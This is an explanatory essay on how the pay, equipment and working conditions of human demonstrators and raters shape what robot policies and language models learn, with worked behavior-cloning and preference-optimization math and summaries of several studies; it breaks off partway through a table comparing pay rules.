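# How demonstrator incentives and labor conditions shape what AI systems learn

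## Paid demonstrators and how AI systems copy them

Developers teach robots and language models many of their skills by example. They pay people to steer robots through chores, film their own housework, write sample answers or judge a system's outputs, then adjust the system until its behavior resembles the examples or earns good judgments. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded actions or written answers a system learns to copy, and a demonstration is one recorded performance of a task. A rater is a person whose scores for outputs, or choices between them, are used in training. Both work under quotas, deadlines and supervisors, which may change what they do, and some of that change may reach the trained system.

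The workforce has grown quickly. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says around 30,000 people work on its platform each week (Dzieza, 2026, *You Could Be Next*). China has more than 40 state-owned centers where people record movements for robots. In July 2026, its labor ministry proposed adding a robot technician job that includes this work to the official list of occupations.

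### Four kinds of work

Teleoperation means steering a robot remotely or through a linked device while a computer logs its sensors and actions. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes a working day at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells movement data, where Fernando Flores does this work. Flores moves a pair of mechanical controllers, and nearby robot arms pick up a coffee pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Flores checks for spills, deletes the attempt if there are any, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times in up to eight hours. *三工视频·新360行之人形机器人训练师丨我是机器人的“班主任”* (柳, 2026), a cheerful portrait from the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a similar job in Qingdao, where Tan Ning wears a virtual-reality headset and repeats one grasp of a water bottle 1,000 times. It also mentions that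 Tan's hand goes numb around the grip.

In egocentric recording, workers do the job themselves, without a robot, and film it with a camera on the head or chest. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (Dawn, 2026) describes Rani N., an engineering graduate in southern India who folds towels in a mock apartment belonging to the data company Objectways. She makes around 90 videos a day of about four minutes each, or six hours of footage of one chore, folding on nearly every part of the bed. Micro1, a Californian data company, has about 4,000 people filming at home and requires at least 10 hours of video a week from each, according to Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (CNN, 2026). It receives more than 160,000 hours a month, or roughly 40 hours a person, so the average recorder appears to deliver about the minimum.

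Unlike teleoperation, these videos do not record which robot actions correspond to what the person did. Developers have to work that out afterwards, because a camera does not capture how hard a hand squeezes and a human hand works differently from a gripper. They still find the footage useful. Yang cites a report by the chip designer Nvidia that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video raised robots' success at tasks such as rolling T-shirts by more than 50 percent.

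People create demonstrations for language models by writing answers to requests. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed, joined a Mercor project with hundreds of people. Each person invented a request that someone might send to a chatbot, wrote the ideal reply, and then wrote a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. One such task took several hours. Some projects also require writers to spell out every step of reasoning behind the reply, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

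Katya's next job was rating what appeared to be real conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Katya scored the conversations on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Employers look for editorial skills in this kind of work. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who judge whether a model's text is clear and accurate. Other raters see two outputs side by side and pick one. Scores can also be used to compare outputs, because an output scored 4 ranks above one scored 2.

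### Who stands between worker and developer

Few of these people work for the company that trains the model. Encord sells its recordings to robot makers and names only a few of them, including the Toyota Research Institute. The chain can be longer in India. Qanat Consulting Services, a subcontractor to Objectways, collects recordings from 2,000 contributors, and Objectways delivers to its own clients. Software often checks the recordings first. Objectways' app, for example, sounds a "hands not detected" alarm when the camera points the wrong way. Staff then sort the footage, and the founder of Objectways told Yang that only about half of it is usable.

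Platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation are the middlemen for language models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as labor brokers between professionals and developers like OpenAI and Meta. Katya's finished tasks went to reviewers further down the line, and managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Dzieza found that workers are normally not told whose model they are training and that, if they find out, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues.

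Some demonstrators work closely with the people who train the models. Zheng Zheng (郑郑) teleoperates robots for the Beijing company Lingyu and gives the recordings to coworkers who train the models. Zheng watches the results and tells them when a prescribed step is awkward for the machine, according to 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 collection of interviews with Chinese data workers. In the same collection, Li Zhe, who recorded dishwashing and parcel labeling in Guangzhou for several months, never saw a robot at work. A developer who has no contact with the demonstrators sees only the recordings, in which a hesitation looks much the same whether the worker was tired, badly equipped or following orders.

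### What behavior cloning copies

A policy, written π, is the trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The expression π(a | s) stands for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Behavior cloning is the most direct way to learn from demonstrations. It adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible, taken over every recorded pair of situation and action:

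−Σ log π(a | s)

If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of 1, that pair adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The best policy by this measure is the one that makes the recorded actions, taken together, as probable as possible. *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a study of robot demonstrations by visitors to a university café, uses an average instead of a sum, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to language models, where the situation is the request plus the answer so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The objective has no term for whether the coffee reached the mug or the answer was true.

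Suppose that 100 demonstrators each pick up a cup once, and 30 of them pause just before the grasp. Let p be the policy's probability of pausing. The sum is then −30 log p − 70 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.3. An ideal clone, meaning one flexible enough to match the data exactly, therefore pauses before three grasps in ten. For a policy that never paused, the sum would be infinite, because each of the 30 recorded pauses would have probability zero. Adding a million demonstrations from people with the same habit would multiply both terms by about 10,000 and leave the minimum at 0.3. The extra data would only make the estimate more precise.

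The pause is a systematic habit, a departure from ideal performance that many demonstrations share. Random error, by contrast, can be reduced by averaging. Suppose each demonstrator aims for the middle of the cup's handle and misses by about 8 millimeters, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The error of the average shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent demonstrations, so it is about 0.8 millimeters after 100 grasps and 0.08 after 10,000. If a badly mounted camera also makes everyone aim 5 millimeters too far left, the average settles 5 millimeters to the left, and more demonstrations don't correct it. A policy that reproduces the whole spread of recorded grasps, rather than their average, will keep missing in both directions however much data it has.

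Real policies differ from the ideal clone in ways that can exaggerate or hide a habit. A policy that always takes the most probable action would never pause in this example, but would always pause if 60 of the 100 demonstrators had done so. A policy that predicts a single average movement can produce one that no demonstrator made. If 70 people approach the cup at 10 centimeters a second and 30 stand still, the policy approaches at 7 centimeters a second.

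Whether a policy has memory also affects how it copies pauses. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that people do not act on the current view alone, and that their past actions and the teleoperation device may also influence what they do. If each of the 30 holds still for ten time steps before reaching, the data contain 300 instances of staying and 100 of reaching, all for the same view of the cup. A policy without memory learns to stay with probability 0.75 at every step. It waits three steps on average, as the demonstrators did, but it hesitates before 75 percent of its grasps, compared with 30 percent of theirs.

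### What a model learns from raters' choices

Preference optimization trains a model to produce the kind of output that raters chose. It usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each output a number r, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

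Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Many developers fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts r, to the recorded choices and then train the language model to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Others skip the reward model and apply the formula directly to the language model's own probabilities. Both methods usually include a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

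Here training can amplify a habit that raters share. Suppose raters in a hurry pick the longer of two equally good answers 70 times in 100. The formula turns that into a reward difference of 0.85 in favor of length. If a model starts out giving long and short answers equally often, its odds of giving the long one at the mathematical optimum are e^(0.85/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the model gives the long answer 70 percent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it does so about 99.98 percent of the time. Developers rarely train all the way to this optimum, and they combine several rewards, so the calculation gives a limit rather than a prediction for any given model. Still, because training can amplify it, a mild bias among raters may deserve more attention than the same bias among demonstrators.

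Careless rating has the subtler effect of understating how strongly attentive raters prefer one answer to another. If attentive raters would prefer A to B nine times in ten, but 40 percent of the workforce clicks at random, A wins only 74 percent of the comparisons. The fitted difference in reward falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. With enough data, A still reliably ranks higher, but more comparisons from the same workforce don't correct the size of the gap.

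### Five causes of one slow demonstration

The formulas include a worker's behavior but not its cause, which matters to anyone who wants to change that behavior or blame the pay scheme for it. For example, a recording might show a robot gripper taking forty seconds to fold a shirt when twenty would be enough.

The worker may have had an incentive to be slow. Mirchandani and colleagues use a definition from economics, in which an incentive is a rule that ties the actions of the principal (here, the data company) to those of the worker. An incentive is aligned when it leads the worker to act in a way that benefits both sides. Xiao Sun, a collector interviewed by 钛媒体, folded clothes with hand-held grippers for an employer in Shanxi that counted minutes of accepted footage and required at least three hours a day. Under this rule, a slow fold earns as much credit as two quick ones but gives the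 robot maker one example instead of two. Sun does not report slowing down for this reason, but did notice that some sloppy movements passed review and that there seemed to be room to slack. To show that the incentive caused slow work, an employer would have to change the rule and keep the same people, task and tools.

The instructions from Sun's employer could also explain the forty seconds. The employer rejected clips shorter than two minutes and wanted different garments, rooms and angles, so Sun had to think of a new way to fold before each repetition. That would slow down even a worker who didn't care about the pay rule.

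Lack of ability is perhaps the most familiar explanation, and Mandlekar and colleagues have evidence on it. They used one platform to collect 50 demonstrations per task from each of six teleoperators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The less skilled groups took longer. In simulation, plain behavior cloning moved a can into the right bin in 83 percent of trials after training on the experienced pair's data and in 57 percent after training on the inexperienced pair's. A policy with memory narrowed that gap to 99 against 92 percent, but on a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, it scored 66 percent against 39. The researchers varied whose data they used but not pay, so the result is evidence about copying but not about incentives. With two people in each group, the study also cannot separate the effect of experience from other differences between them.

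Equipment can also make demonstrations harder. Sun found the grippers stiff and hard to angle. Thin cloth slipped out of them, and one garment often took more than ten attempts. Xiao Ran, a collector in Chongqing, quit a similar job after a couple of weeks because the grippers, which weighed half a kilogram or more each, were clumsy and exhausting. Xiao Ran moved to a project that used only a head camera. Giving the same person a different tool would test how much the equipment matters.

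Selection determines who makes the recordings. Zheng's employer asked applicants whether they played video games and had them operate a robot at the interview. Mercor screens its professionals with an AI-conducted interview that staff then review, according to Fortune (2026). Workers also select themselves by deciding whether to stay. Many of Sun's coworkers left within two weeks, and a company that keeps losing its practiced workers will record slower folding even if no individual slows down. Selection complicates studies of pay because a higher rate can make current workers try harder and also attract different applicants. Researchers can separate these two effects by hiring people first and then assigning pay rates at random.

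### Four premises

The claim that working conditions shape what AI systems learn joins four premises:

1. Conditions such as pay, time pressure or job insecurity change what workers do.
2. The changed conduct passes the checks between recording and training.
3. Training copies it into the model.
4. Later filtering and further training leave it in place.

All four have to hold, and each is a matter of degree. Suppose a new pay rule leads 30 of 100 demonstrators to pause before the grasp when none did before. If reviewers throw out only 20 of those recordings, 10 pauses remain among 80 demonstrations, and the ideal clone pauses one time in eight. A later round of training on corrected grasps could remove the habit altogether. A pay rule can therefore have a large effect on workers but little or no effect on the finished robot. The checks keep Flores's spills from reaching customers because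 those attempts are deleted, but the pace of the pouring and the way the gripper takes the handle do reach them.

Zheng describes a habit that seems to have passed from operator to robot. While teleoperating, Zheng sometimes closed the gripper on nothing without meaning to, and the trained model's gripper also made small idle twitches. The rules also called for both hands to start level in front of the body, but some operators held them higher, and the robot's starting position was high as well. If Zheng is right about the source, these movements passed review and the model learned them. But nobody tested this by training a second model on recordings without the twitch, and Zheng attributes the twitch to an unconscious habit and doesn't mention pay or deadlines.

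## How much of a demonstrator's habits survives training

Zheng's twitching gripper illustrates the third premise, that training copies a habit into the model, but does not prove it. A proper test compares several policies whose training data differ only in how much of the habit they contain. The Maniformer team at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot ran such a test and published it in November as *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026).

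### Detours that reappear in the robot

In the team's task, a robot picks up a block with its right arm, puts it down, and then does the same with its left. The team built four training sets of 100 demonstrations each. One set was all clean recordings, and in the other three, recordings with pauses and detours replaced 20, 50 or 80 of the clean ones. On average, the wrist traveled 33 percent farther in the replacements than in the clean recordings, and there were 1.6 pauses of more than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1. The replacements also had about 1.8 times as much jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is higher in rough movements. The team then trained a copy of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on each set and measured how the four copies moved a real robot.

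| Share of recordings with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the trained policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the trained policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time the policy took (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

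Between the clean set and the 80 percent set, the average path grew by 0.215 meters in the demonstrations and by 0.194 meters in the policy's runs, so the policy kept about 90 percent of the added distance. It kept only about 45 percent of the added jerk. It also took 29 percent longer to finish, although its wrist moved at nearly the same speed as before. Most of the extra time went into longer paths and more waiting.

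A perfect copy of the demonstrators would have kept all of their extra path length and jerk. The trained policy came close to this for path length but not for jerk, probably because jolts come at different moments in different recordings, so a policy that partly averages over the recordings smooths them out. A detour takes the arm to a different place and is harder to average away. π0.5 picked up the detours from 100 demonstrations even though it had already been trained on a great deal of other robot data.

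The pauses affected the policy in a less recognizable way. The number of brief slowdowns in its movements did not rise steadily with the share of detours, going from 24 per ten runs to 23, 37 and 32. But the arm reversed direction more often (10.0 times instead of 3.2), and its speed rose and fell more often per meter. The policy plans its movements in short chunks, and the jump in velocity from one chunk to the next more than doubled. The team guesses that pauses and corrections link the same situation to several different actions, so that successive plans conflict. If so, an operator's pauses can make a robot move unsteadily, and an engineer who looked only for copied pauses would miss the effect. At the usual 30 to 60 recordings a second, a one-second pause also adds dozens of nearly identical entries to the dataset. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*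 (2026) describes this problem as common in teleoperated data.

Even the policy trained on clean data moved the wrist 11 centimeters farther than its demonstrators did. A trained robot's roundabout movement is therefore weak evidence that anyone demonstrated it. The 90 percent figure is informative because of the comparison between policies.

That figure comes from one task and one policy model, and the team acknowledges that some of its results rest on a single training run. AgiBot collects robot data on a large scale, so the team has some interest in a result that makes careful collection look worthwhile. Within those limits, this is experimental evidence for the third premise, because the team itself set the share of detours. The team did not vary pay or deadlines, which are the subject of the first premise, and it measured the policies without further training that might have removed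 the detours.

### Extra motion that comes from the equipment

Maniformer attributes much of the pausing and correcting in teleoperated data to the equipment. For example, when the video lags behind the robot, the operator notices an overshoot late, waits for the picture to catch up and then steers back. In a simulated reaching task with a 2-centimeter target, operators took about 13 seconds on average. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled that to 26 seconds, and a delay of 800 milliseconds raised it to about 62.

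Awkward controls had a similar effect. The team asked operators to pick an item up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers drove every part of the robot's body, and 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset steered the base and head and software positioned the waist. An employer who saw only the recordings from the first setup might conclude that the operators were wasting time.

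These two experiments show that equipment changes demonstrations, but not whether those changes carry over to the policy. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) reports a test in which one expert operator recorded 50 demonstrations with each of two methods for converting human movements into robot movements. The task involved reaching for a box between wine glasses. The policy trained on recordings from the new method succeeded about three times as often as the other, and the researchers suspect that smoother demonstrations were the reason. Because the same person recorded every demonstration, differences in skill between people cannot explain the gap. However, that operator may have been better suited to one method, and the researchers had developed the more successful method themselves.

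What operators see on the screen also affects their demonstrations. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a multi-fingered robot hand. Those who saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts. Those whose display emphasized only the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600, and their movements were also more consistent across attempts on most measures. A manager comparing the groups by output would have found the second more than a third more productive, even though pay did not differ between them.

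Equipment can change the result of cloning even when the demonstrated motion stays the same. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) studied the controller that sits between a policy and the motors. The policy names a target position, and the controller pulls the arm toward it like a spring with a damper. A stiff controller pulls hard even when the arm is only slightly off target. The researchers took simulated demonstrations and recalculated the target positions for each controller setting, so that the arm always followed almost exactly the same path. Cloning worked best with soft, heavily damped controllers in all six tasks. The ranking was the same on a real robot, where they collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings.

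The policies for soft controllers matched the recorded actions less closely than the others but performed better, because a soft controller turns a wrong target into only a small wrong movement. A policy's fit to its training data therefore does not reliably predict how faithfully the robot will reproduce a demonstrator's movements. The 90 percent in the Maniformer experiment also applies to only one combination of policy, controller and task, and with another controller the robot might reproduce more or less of the same detour.

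The Maniformer team found that a minority of good recordings could make up for one kind of fault, poor robot calibration. The team simulated it by shifting the recorded joint angles by fixed amounts, then trained policies to hand a test tube from one arm to the other and insert it into a rack. A policy trained on four groups of 25 shifted recordings completed the precise part of the task in 26.7 percent of trials. When 25 correct recordings replaced one of the groups, the policy succeeded in 66.7 percent, about as often as one trained entirely on correct data. A policy trained only on shifts that averaged to zero succeeded in 20 percent, which shows that errors that cancel out across a dataset can still do damage if they make each recording misleading.

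In the detour experiment, by contrast, 20 clean demonstrations among 100 did not keep the robot from taking detours. The results probably differ because the data was flawed in different ways. In the shifted recordings, only the joint readings were wrong. The team stored each action as a change in joint angle, which a constant shift does not affect, so the actions were still correct. The team believes that the policy learned to rely more on the cameras. A detour is part of the action itself, which behavior cloning copies, and the policy has no other source from which to learn that the action was wasteful.

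### Decisions that depend on what the robot cannot see

A demonstrator's good habit can also disappear in training. In another Maniformer experiment, the robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up a block outside its initial field of view. The team collected demonstrations in three ways and tested each resulting policy 30 times.

In the first version, the operator stood next to the robot, could see the block, and immediately reached with the nearer hand. The trained policy chose the correct arm in 50 percent of trials, no better than chance. In the second, the operator had the same view as the robot but already knew where the block was, and the policy chose correctly in 53 percent. In the third, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing a hand, and the policy chose correctly every time. It also completed the whole task in 60 percent of trials, compared with 33 and 40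 percent for the other two. The size of the improvement is uncertain after only thirty trials, but the team's 95 percent interval for the gain in arm choice over the second version is 27 to 64 points.

The formula for behavior cloning predicts this failure. If the block is on the left in half of the demonstrations, and the robot's view is always the same when it chooses an arm, the ideal clone uses each arm half the time and is right half the time. Even if the operators chose correctly in every recording, the robot would learn only how often they used each arm.

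The result matters for incentives because looking takes time. An operator who remembers where the block is can skip the look, finish sooner and still record a successful demonstration. A worker paid per item would have a reason to do that, although the team did not vary pay and has no evidence that anyone did. The experiment also qualifies the finding about detours. Leaning over to look makes a demonstration longer, so an employer who rejected every slow or roundabout recording could throw out the movements that taught the robot which arm to use.

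### Skilled, unskilled and clashing demonstrators

Older studies compared people instead of movements. Mandlekar and colleagues released their recordings in 2021 as the robomimic dataset, which other researchers still use. On the square-nut task, called Square, the two better operators averaged 185 time steps per demonstration and the two worst averaged 357. Plain behavior cloning succeeded in 58.7 percent of trials after training on 100 demonstrations from the better pair, compared with 22.0 percent after training on 100 from the worst pair.

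Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered plain cloning's score from 58.7 to 46.7 percent but raised the score of a policy with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. A plausible explanation is that a policy without memory is trained on two people's conflicting actions in the same position, with nothing to distinguish them, while a policy with memory can use the last few movements to identify whose style it is following and so benefit from twice as much data. The improvement is not large compared with the variation between training runs, and the reported scores come from the best point in each run, which inflates them for every policy. Still, the comparison suggests that the harm from poor demonstrations depends partly on which kind of policy a developer chooses.

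Operators' skill still mattered when the policy had memory. When a single proficient operator supplied all 200 demonstrations, the policy with memory succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that, for a policy with memory and a limit of 25 seconds per attempt on the Square task, about 62 demonstrations from the worst pair of operators did as much good as 40 from the better pair. At that rate, a buyer who cared only about success would save money by hiring the less skilled operators if each of their recordings cost less than about 65 percent of the price of one from the better pair. The calculation counts a slow success the same as a fast one, as long as the robot finishes within the time limit.

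Demonstrations from competent people can also conflict. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two operators who fetch a nut from a table. One moves across and then down, and the other does the reverse. Both ways work, but a policy trained on a mixture may begin one and switch to the other partway through. The researchers trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of the Square task from a proficient operator, and it succeeded 38.7 percent of the time. They then added recordings from one further source at a time. More data from the same operator raised the rate to 54.3 percent, while data from three other people changed it to 40.3, 37.3 and 27.3 percent. Those three belonged to the better and middle groups of the robomimic operators, so the least skilled operators did not cause the drop.

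Gandhi and colleagues then tried to change how people demonstrate. Their interface first showed new operators five examples of the existing style. A light then turned red whenever an operator, in a familiar situation, took an action that was unlikely under the current policy. If too much of a demonstration was incompatible, the interface rejected it and showed the operator where it had gone wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to work with or without this guidance on a task with a round nut. The original policy succeeded in 13.3 percent of trials. Adding data from unguided operators lowered the average to 9.6 percent, and adding data from guided operators raised it to 15.7 percent.

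The difference was much larger in a trial where a real robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original policy, based on 15 demonstrations, succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. Adding five demonstrations from an unguided person cut that to 30 percent on average, while adding five from the same person with guidance raised it to 85 percent. Only four people took part, and all worked without guidance first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

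These results support more of the chain of premises than the other robot studies in this section. The nut experiment randomly assigned guidance, which an employer controls, and followed its effect through to the trained policy. It is therefore experimental evidence for the first three premises together, but only for instructions and feedback, and it does not show that pay would have a comparable effect. The guided group's data had also passed a stricter check, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of what people learned from the effect of what the interface rejected.

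A simple success check may reveal little about a demonstrator's skill. In *Learning Where it Matters* (July 2026), Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues had an experienced operator and a novice each record 100 attempts at two tasks, stocking a tightly packed shelf and stacking LEGO bricks. They discarded the failures and trained the same kind of policy on each person's remaining attempts. On the shelf task, the novice's policy succeeded in 34 percent of 50 trials and the expert's in 38 percent, a difference of two trials. On the LEGO task, the novice's policy succeeded in 22 percent of trials and the expert's in 60 percent.

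Yet the novice had failed slightly less often than the expert while recording, in 27 LEGO attempts compared with 30. A company that kept every successful attempt would have accepted more of the novice's work. The important differences were in the successful demonstrations. Across both tasks, the novice's took 27 seconds on average, compared with 24 for the expert's, varied more in speed and often solved the task in different ways. This bears on both the second and third premises, because weaker demonstrations passed the check and then produced a weaker policy. However, the comparison was a side result in a paper that promotes automatic data collection, and it had only one person at each level of experience, so it cannot separate inexperience from personal style.

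None of these comparisons grouped operators by their working conditions. They also measured success, which shows whether a demonstrator's habits hurt performance but not which habits the robot acquired. The Maniformer experiment is the more direct test because it measured the same movement in the demonstrations and in the policy.

### A slight preference among raters

Readers have noticed that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters' choices could be responsible. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, one from before the company trained it on human preferences and one from after, and had each version continue them.

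The later version used some words far more often. "Underscore" as a verb went from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. The second ratio is uncertain, since 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in the earlier version's 2.3 million words. Unlike the earlier version, the later one had learned from example answers as well as preference training, and the writers of those answers could have introduced some of the words. Juzek and Ward think this unlikely, but they cannot rule it out from this comparison.

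They therefore tested whether people prefer texts that contain such words. The later version of Llama wrote hundreds of variants of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers scored each variant by how many of the suspect words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had grown more. They removed variants containing the most notorious words, such as "delve", because readers might recognize them as signs of machine writing. An earlier study by Juzek and Ward (2024), *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had been inconclusive partly because participants seemed wary of "delve". From the remaining variants, the researchers made 30 pairs of similar-length texts, each with one text that had many of the suspect words and one that had few.

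Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people online from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Participants earned about $15 an hour and saw 20 of the pairs and five test items. Two of the test items were gold questions, which contained an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants: 158 for failing these questions, 11 for completing too little, and 18 for repeatedly answering faster than anyone could have read the texts. This left 4,039 ratings.

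The remaining participants chose the text rich in suspect words 52.4 percent of the time and the other text 47.6 percent. This difference is unlikely to be chance according to a standard test that assumes the ratings are independent. They are not, because each person gave many ratings and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this, which gives the same 52.4 percent with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That puts the estimate only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The very high significance they report for this model comes from comparing 52.4 percent with zero rather than 50 percent. The preference may be real, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

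The results for "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, complicate the explanation further. Participants chose the richer text only 46.6 percent of the time when that text contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. The word may have become as conspicuous as "delve", but whatever the reason, raters with these tastes would not have taught a model to use it more.

The study thus partly supports the third premise. It found a possible preference that training could copy, and a model that uses many of the preferred words more often. Juzek and Ward did not connect the two by training a model on their participants' choices, and they did not vary working conditions. They suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which would make the preference a product of the job, but they also consider age and dialect as possible causes.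 Giving some raters more time than others could help tell these explanations apart.

### How training can enlarge a slight preference

A preference of 52.4 percent seems too small to change how a chatbot writes, but preference optimization can enlarge it, as in the example of raters who favored longer answers. The size of the effect follows from the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. If π₀(y) is the probability that the model gives to a text y before this training, and π(y) the probability afterward, that quantity is:

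Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second, weighted by β, is the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

Now take two texts, A and B, and shift a tiny amount of probability, ε, from B to A. The average reward rises by ε(r(A) − r(B)). The penalty rises by βε[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]. At the best possible policy, no such shift brings any improvement, so the two changes must be equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

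π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The ideal policy therefore multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(reward difference/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward difference of log(52.4/47.6), or 0.096. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 0.96 and the odds grow by a factor of about 2.6. A model that initially wrote both kinds of text equally often would then write the richer kind 72 percent of the time. The small difference in reward has this large an effect because the penalty is weak.

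The same formula magnifies errors in measuring the preference. Given the standard error in Juzek and Ward's model, their data are reasonably compatible with any true preference between about 49 and 55.5 percent. With β at 0.1, that range corresponds to factors between about 0.8 and 9, from a slight aversion to the suspect words to a strong preference for them.

Like the calculation about longer answers, this one is idealized. It compares two complete abstracts that differ in many suspect words at once, so the factor of 2.6 does not predict the growth of any single word. In ordinary training data, answers also differ in accuracy, tone and length, and a reward model has to detect the raters' slight preference for certain words among much stronger preferences. Still, the calculation shows that a preference too weak for any individual rater to notice could become visible in a model's writing.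 Testing whether this happened in Llama would require training one copy on these raters' choices and another on choices without the preference, then comparing how often each uses the words.

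## Pay schemes and what each one rewards

The experiments on copied detours and overused words did not test the first premise, that working conditions change what workers do. Pay is one of those conditions. Every pay scheme ties money to something an employer can count, such as hours, recordings or approvals. What is counted suggests how workers will respond, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

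### What an employer can count

Hourly pay rewards time worked. An operator who makes 10 recordings in an hour earns as much as one who makes 15, so operators earn nothing extra by rushing, concentrating harder, attempting a difficult grasp or repeating a clumsy one. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes how Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, handed out head cameras in an Indian market. Nagraj, who owns a small grocery shop, wears one while sorting stock and serving customers. He earns the same fee for an hour of waiting behind the counter as for an hour of handling goods, although a robot could probably learn much less from the waiting.

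Many hourly rates in this business are paid per hour of video, not per hour of work. According to Dawn, Objectways pays Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who films housework in Chennai, 250 rupees (just over two dollars) for an hour of video. This rewards keeping the camera running, because time spent adjusting the head strap or planning the next chore is unpaid.

Pay per item, a fixed sum for each task submitted, rewards speed and, if workers have a choice, picking easy tasks. For example, in OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), a project that taught a model to play the video game Minecraft, five workers sorted screenshots into three categories for one cent each, with no extra pay for a second look at a confusing one. OpenAI estimated five seconds per image, or $7.20 an hour, but its own trial of the task took less than three seconds per image, or more than $12 an hour.

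Under pay per accepted item, workers earn only from tasks that pass a quality check, so they have a reason to learn what reviewers look for but no financial reason to take care over anything else. In *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money*, a reporter filmed five minutes of dishwashing for the platform Luel, which wanted hands visible 95 percent of the time. Luel rejected the clip for showing hands in too few frames, then accepted it a few days later even though it had measured only 83 percent. A worker who needs the money has good reason to keep both hands in view, even if that means washing the dishes less well.

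The unit of payment also affects which recordings a scheme rewards. *Egocentric Video Capture Specialist*, a job listing from the data company Claru, offers payment per accepted hour of recording. This rewards long recordings, whereas a fixed sum per accepted clip rewards many short ones. Xiao Sun's employer in Shanxi also based its rule on recording time, counting accepted minutes.

Bonuses and penalties modify these schemes. Mercor's guide for companies that buy training data lists bonuses per task, bonuses for reaching a target number of hours, and higher rates for better or more complex work. A bonus with a threshold, such as an extra $5 an hour for a pass rate of at least 90 percent, matters most to workers close to the threshold, because a worker at 95 percent earns nothing more by reaching 99 and one at 60 percent may not try to reach 90. Penalties take money away for rejected or late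 work, which discourages mistakes but also discourages people from attempting tasks where mistakes are likely.

Prizes reward doing better than other people, so they do little to motivate anyone far behind the leaders. Unpaid recognition, such as points or a place on a leaderboard, encourages whatever earns it, but only among people who care about it.

### A careful operator and a hasty one

Suppose two teleoperators put cups on a shelf. The careful one makes 12 demonstrations an hour, and 95 percent pass the company's check. The hasty one makes 20, and 70 percent pass. In an average hour, the company accepts 11.4 demonstrations from the careful operator and 14 from the hasty one.

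| Pay rule | Careful operator earns per hour | Hasty operator earns per hour | Company's cost per accepted item, careful | Company's cost per accepted item, hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 an hour | $22.00 | $22.00 | $1.93 | $1.57 |
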